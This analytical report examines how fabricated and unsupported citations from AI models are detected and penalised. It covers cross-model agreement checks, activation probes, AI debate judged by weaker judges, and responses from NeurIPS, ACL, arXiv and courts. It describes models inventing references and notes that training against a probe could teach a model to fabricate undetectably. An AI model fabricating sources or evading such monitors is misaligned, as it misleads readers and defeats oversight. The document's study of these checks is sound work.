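Anyone can have a model write the same paper three times with no memory of its previous attempts, but a reviewer can't ask this of a human author. In Naser's audit, references that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a database record 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for references it gave in at least two.

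Comparing models gave a similar pattern. Titles cited by only one of the ten models matched 16.5% of the time, and titles cited by two matched 87.4% of the time. Naser gives both 91.8% and 95.6% as the rate for three models. Both figures can be right if the first is for exactly three models and the second is for three or more, since the rate for five or more was 97%.

Naser describes this as a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting one model. But the 16.5% refers only to titles that no other model produced. About 58% of all the citations had a confirmed match, so a citation that three models agree on is about 1.6 times as likely to have one as an average citation.

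Naser also used a strict matching rule that counted near matches as hallucinations, but an AI checker with web search judged 71 of 75 such references to be real. If a model gets a title slightly wrong, the reference will usually match neither the database nor another model's version. Agreement between models may therefore reflect accurate recall of titles as much as the existence of the works. Requiring agreement also discards real but obscure papers that only one model cites, and Naser doesn't report how many.

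Agreement between models is a useful check on whether a reference exists because invented references vary, so a title that two models both give probably comes from something both encountered in training. But the question of whether a study supports a claim has only two answers, so any two models that get it wrong will agree. This will happen often if they share a weakness such as overstating findings.

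Related models add even less. Naser measured the overlap between two models' references as the number of titles both gave divided by the number either gave. The overlap was between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs, but 0.54 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. It includes correct references, so it doesn't measure shared mistakes, but it suggests that two models from one developer are far from independent.

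Neither method checks references against anything outside the models, and training could make both fail. If developers reward consistent answers, a model may learn to invent the same reference every time. Fabricated references that enter published papers can also enter the training text of many models. The phantom article from Elsevier's author guidelines, for example, might well pass a test of agreement today.

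Reading a model's internal activity is another check with no human equivalent. The probes described earlier could tell real citations from fabricated ones in one small model, but only developers and people with access to the model's weights can use them. Training a model to pass a probe could also teach it to fabricate citations without producing the activity the probe detects.

### Letting an opponent quote the source

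In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Each model can point out when the other quotes selectively, as opposing lawyers can in court. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without opposition.

The best-known early experiments used reading questions about a story that the debaters could see and the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises these experiments, including work by Khan and colleagues in 2024, as showing that debate can beat consultancy by bringing out evidence from the hidden text. The judge's position is close to that of a reader who hasn't opened a source. In the tea example, an opponent with access to the trial could quote the sentence about hot water.

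When researchers later extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, debate had a smaller advantage. The same paper points out that some experiments require the consultant to defend an assigned answer, even one it would not have chosen. That makes consultancy look worse than it would be in normal use.

Judges also make mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges who followed debates about disputed factual claims were right 70.1% of the time. GPT-4o did about as well, at 69.8%, and AI judges instructed to take on human-like personas reached 78.5%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less favourable to AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4's final accuracy as a judge did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy, although it became slightly less confident in every condition. The two studies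 used different questions and judges, so they don't settle whether an AI judge can replace a person. They do suggest that bringing out the evidence is not enough if the judge doesn't act on it.

How useful debate is for checking citations depends on what the opponent can access. An opponent who sees only the answer can attack its reasoning but adds no new evidence. One who has the cited source can expose a misleading extract. One who can search the literature could find the seven missing trials, but none of these experiments tested that.

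Training debaters to win again selects for approval, because the judge's verdict becomes the reward. But a misleading quotation is now risky, because the opponent gains by finding the sentence it left out. This protection works only if the opponent can find the omission and the judge can recognise that it matters.

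## How peer review, correction and sanctions have fared

Even a good checking tool only flags a citation, and a person then has to act on the flag. Scholars have long relied on peer review, correction, declared interests and penalties for this. Fabricated references have recently tested most of these practices.

### What the NeurIPS reviewers missed

In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting fabricated references, published a list of 100 "hallucinated" references from 53 papers that NeurIPS had accepted for its 2025 conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) says that the company scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and that a person verified every reference on the list. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper.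 The NeurIPS board told Goldman (2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*) that the conference had also instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations.

Ansari sorted the references by their most obvious fault and judged 66 to be entirely invented. Another 27 mixed real and invented details. One of these named a group of authors who had written a paper together in 2020, but gave the wrong title, volume and page numbers. Four had an arXiv number or link that led to an unrelated paper, two contained unfilled placeholders, and one had a suitable title that matched no real work.

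Ansari also recorded a secondary fault for each reference, and these faults help explain why the list looked plausible. In 63 cases the fault was an invented title that suited the subject, so a reviewer who read only the title would have found it relevant. In 29 it was an identifier belonging to another work, so a reviewer who clicked the link would often have reached a real paper. The coding procedure assigned every reference a secondary category, which guaranteed what Ansari calls a critical finding, that all 100 references had more than one fault.

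Plausibility can't be the only reason reviewers missed these references, because some were so absurd that anyone who read them should have noticed. Two named "Firstname Lastname" as an author, another credited "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang", and several had arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX". Most reviewers probably did not read the reference lists closely, in which case more plausible references would have made little difference to them.

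GPTZero benefits commercially from finding many errors, and its cofounder told Goldman that ICLR, another AI conference, had hired the company to check submissions. GPTZero says its tool catches 99% of flawed citations, but it caught only 72% of the fakes in Shi and colleagues' test. The company published each flagged reference with the reason for flagging it, so readers can check individual cases. The list is less useful for estimating how many cited works don't exist, because GPTZero also counts real works with altered titles or authors.

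Ansari classed "Mineclip", by Mehdi Azabou and others, as a total fabrication, but the researchers who cited it in one listed paper said they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper with the same first author. Ansari also suggests that a model learned another of the false references from a different paper in its training data. However, that paper and the NeurIPS paper both have "NFL-BA" and "near-field light bundle adjustment" in their titles. They are probably versions of the same work, and the researchers may have kept their own bad reference.

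The conference board replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might, for example, have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. The "Mineclip" correction shows that something like this can happen. Ansari objects that citations provide evidence, let readers trace a result to its source and give credit to the right people. An invented reference does none of these things, unlike one with a misspelt name, which still lets readers identify the source.

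Both arguments have some force, because how much a nonexistent reference matters depends on what it was cited for. A proof can be sound even if the introduction cites a nonexistent survey, but a claim that rests on a nonexistent experiment has lost its support. Neither GPTZero nor Ansari recorded which claims the 100 references were meant to support, so their work can't show how much damage the errors did.

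Reputation did have some effect. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that Kyunghyun Cho, a well-known AI researcher and co-author of one of the papers, publicly apologised. A post reproduced by GPTZero shows that he and a colleague also checked the references, published an account of what happened and notified the conference.

### Rejection after acceptance

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) was stricter at its 2026 conference. During final checks on accepted papers, the organisers found over 100 that cited nonexistent literature and rejected them. In their statement, the organisers said that an automated system flagged possible problems and senior members of the programme committee then confirmed that the references did not exist. According to a later update, the association's executive decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

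The organisers did not have to prove that anyone had used AI, because their rule covers nonexistent references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". An AI-specific rule would not cover an author who copied a false reference from Google Scholar without using a language model. Human confirmation was also essential, because when Sakai and colleagues audited earlier language-technology conferences, most papers with a single flagged reference turned out to contain no fabrication.

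ACL reviewers had found many nonexistent references at an earlier stage, which led to further rejections, but over 100 affected papers still got past them. The organisers caught those papers by checking references systematically while they could still stop publication.

### Corrections after publication

Later correction has been much less thorough. Topaz and colleagues followed their biomedical audit with one of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing, from January 2023 to March 2026. They classified 1,135 references in 619 papers as fabricated. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), a reposted press release, reports that journals had retracted two of the 619 papers (about 0.3%) by the time of the audit.

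Editors did not necessarily ignore the other 617 papers knowingly. Many of the papers were recent, editors may not have known about the problem, and a correction is often more suitable than a retraction. Experts also confirmed only 85.8% of a sample of the flagged references as fabricated. Even so, an author who published a fabricated reference had little reason to expect a retraction.

In another study, the same team found that fabricated references were about twice as common in medRxiv preprints as in peer-reviewed medical articles (37.2 versus 16.4 per 10,000). Zhao and colleagues followed individual bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that most of the suspect references were still there, so the difference does not show that peer review removes half of the fabrications. The two results are compatible if journals reject some of the papers that contain fabrications but seldom correct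 the ones they accept. Researchers whose articles passed peer review may also have been more careful from the start.

Editors have acted in some severe cases. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. In South Korea, researchers withdrew their own paper after 11 of its references turned out to be invented. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that a South Korean journal retracted a study of China's space industry with errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references, and that the study's author received a three-year publication ban.

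### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv's moderation policy makes everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, including incorrect references that an AI tool wrote. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired its computer science section, set out the penalty. Authors face a one-year ban if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. His examples, as quoted by 404 Media, were hallucinated references, chatbot remarks left in the text, and a note telling the authors to fill in the real numbers from their experiments. His justification was that "this means we can't trust anything in the paper".

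One offence is enough for a ban. But according to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator must first flag the paper, a section chair must independently confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. Dietterich said that after the ban, arXiv would accept an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), saying that arXiv imposes this condition in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed submissions.

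There is little evidence so far about what the policy has achieved. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet summarising a report in *Nature*, says that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references, but does not say how many. Submissions have continued to grow, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026 (Gault, 2026). arXiv then limited each author to two new papers a month, but still received 42,000 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

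These totals count papers, not fabricated references, so they can't show whether the ban has made authors more careful. A better test would compare the rate of fabricated references in submissions before and after May 2026, then compare that change with the change on a server without such a penalty.

*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to police it at scale. Nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day. If each paper had 40 references and each took five minutes to look up, every moderator would need about 11 hours a day for references alone. arXiv therefore uses an algorithm to identify suspect papers, but Sigurðsson says such tools don't stay useful for long because AI changes and users react to arXiv's measures.

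A rough calculation suggests that detection matters more than severity. Suppose an author submits a paper with 40 unchecked references and a 10% chance that at least one is fabricated, and arXiv catches 0.3% of papers with fabrications, about the share that journals had retracted in the audit above. With a one-year ban, the author's average suspension would be less than three hours, and checking the references would take longer than that. A ten-year ban would raise the average to only about a day, while keeping the one-year ban and catching half of the offending papers would raise it to 18 days.

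Real authors don't calculate like this, and the public embarrassment of a ban may worry them more than the ban itself. But Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of laboratories produced a similar result.

Courts have punished fabricated references for longer. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions, from many countries, involving AI-fabricated material. Fabrications should be easier to detect in court, because the opposing side has a strong incentive to look up each case. The fines have not stopped the problem, but there may be fewer cases than there would have been without them, since lawyers' use of AI was growing at the same time.

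### Honest errors and shared blame

Critics of arXiv's ban say it punishes small mistakes too heavily. Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher, argued that a copying error can slip into a long, otherwise good paper, and that the peer-review requirement that follows the ban would make the penalty permanent. The economist James Miller asked how an author could verify a citation in a language he doesn't know, or one on technical material that only a co-author understands. Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes both.

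According to Sigurðsson, the extra requirement is not automatic and usually ends after three papers, which partly answers Ambrogioni. Miller's objection is strong against a rule that every author must confirm what every source says, but weaker against a rule about fabricated references, since an author can search for a title without understanding the work. One co-author can also run the search for the whole team.

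Joint punishment can still be unfair to people who reasonably trusted a colleague. arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, but only if they consented to the paper. It makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members, and leaves them to identify and discipline whoever submitted the paper without clearance. Teams of ten get no such exception, though a junior member may have no more control over the reference list than a member of a large collaboration does.

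Editors could scale penalties to the number of fabricated references in a paper. Topaz argues that they should not treat a paper with one unverifiable reference like a paper with five or more. In his team's audit, 27 of the 619 affected papers had at least five, and these 27 contained more than a third of all the fabricated references. Editors could therefore reserve the heaviest penalties for a small group of papers and still deal with much of the problem. A single false reference might call for a correction and a check of the rest of the reference list, especially if the authors can produce the real source.

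Existing penalties also mostly miss unsupported and selective citation. A moderator can prove that a cited work does not exist, but proving that a paper unfairly ignored relevant trials requires expert judgement. If penalties cover only fabricated references, authors can avoid them by using a lookup tool to check that each reference exists, without reading any more of their sources.

In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis (2026) argues that long reference lists no longer show much scholarship. He proposes that journals and conferences require fewer references, each tied to a claim, and an archived record of an AI-assisted literature search, including the queries and the papers retrieved. Readers could then spot selective citation by comparing the trials the search found with those the author cited. The record would not help if the search itself was biased, and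 the proposal is still untested.

### Who should answer for the model

ACL, arXiv and the New York court all penalised the people who submitted the text, and none penalised the developer of the AI system. Starting with users is reasonable because they choose what to submit and know what each citation is supposed to support. But penalising them puts pressure on the developer only if customers complain or switch to another product.

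Developers can prevent some errors with less effort than users can. Tay explains how a research tool can label the papers it has retrieved, have the model cite those labels, and use ordinary code to reject any label not in the set. He tested 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found none fabricated, though with a sample that small the true rate could be as high as about 3%. By contrast, Topaz's team reported in a preprint that 26 language models fabricated 55% of the medical references they were asked to supply.

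This suggests that a developer that offers citations as a feature could reasonably be required to ensure that the works exist, while users would remain responsible for checking that the works support the claims they cite them for. Evans and colleagues' proposed rule against negligent falsehoods also supports this division. Developers might respond by making their systems refuse to give references, which would protect the developers but make the systems less useful. The rule would also be hard to apply to models that people download and run themselves, because the developer can't update those copies.

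### Substitutes for reputation and declared interests

A scholar's reputation is useful because past work helps predict how the same person will behave. A model's name is less informative, since a new version may cite less accurately than the old one, as Onweller and colleagues found. The closest substitute is an error record for each version, with separate figures for fabricated references, unsupported citations and omitted evidence. The record should also include whether the model could search and what kinds of questions the testers asked.

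Onweller's and Topaz's teams have tried parts of this by testing many models side by side, but a user can't combine their separate studies into a continuous record. That record would also need new questions and independent auditors.

Declared interests let readers adjust for possible bias. Anyone who knows that GPTZero sells detection software, for example, has a reason to check its list. A model has no income to declare, but its training may have rewarded it for pleasing raters or for citing many sources. If developers disclosed what they rewarded and what the graders could see, users would know which errors to look for. The papers on WebGPT and GopherCite described their rating procedures in detail, but developers of commercial assistants rarely publish as much. None of the experiments on readers tested whether such disclosure helps people judge citations.

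Retraining a model is the nearest equivalent to making a careless scholar change her habits, but it changes behaviour directly, without relying on fear of punishment. Chandna and colleagues, for example, raised accuracy in experiments by repairing the training set-up. However, ACL, arXiv and the court in *Mata* did not require any developer to retrain a model.
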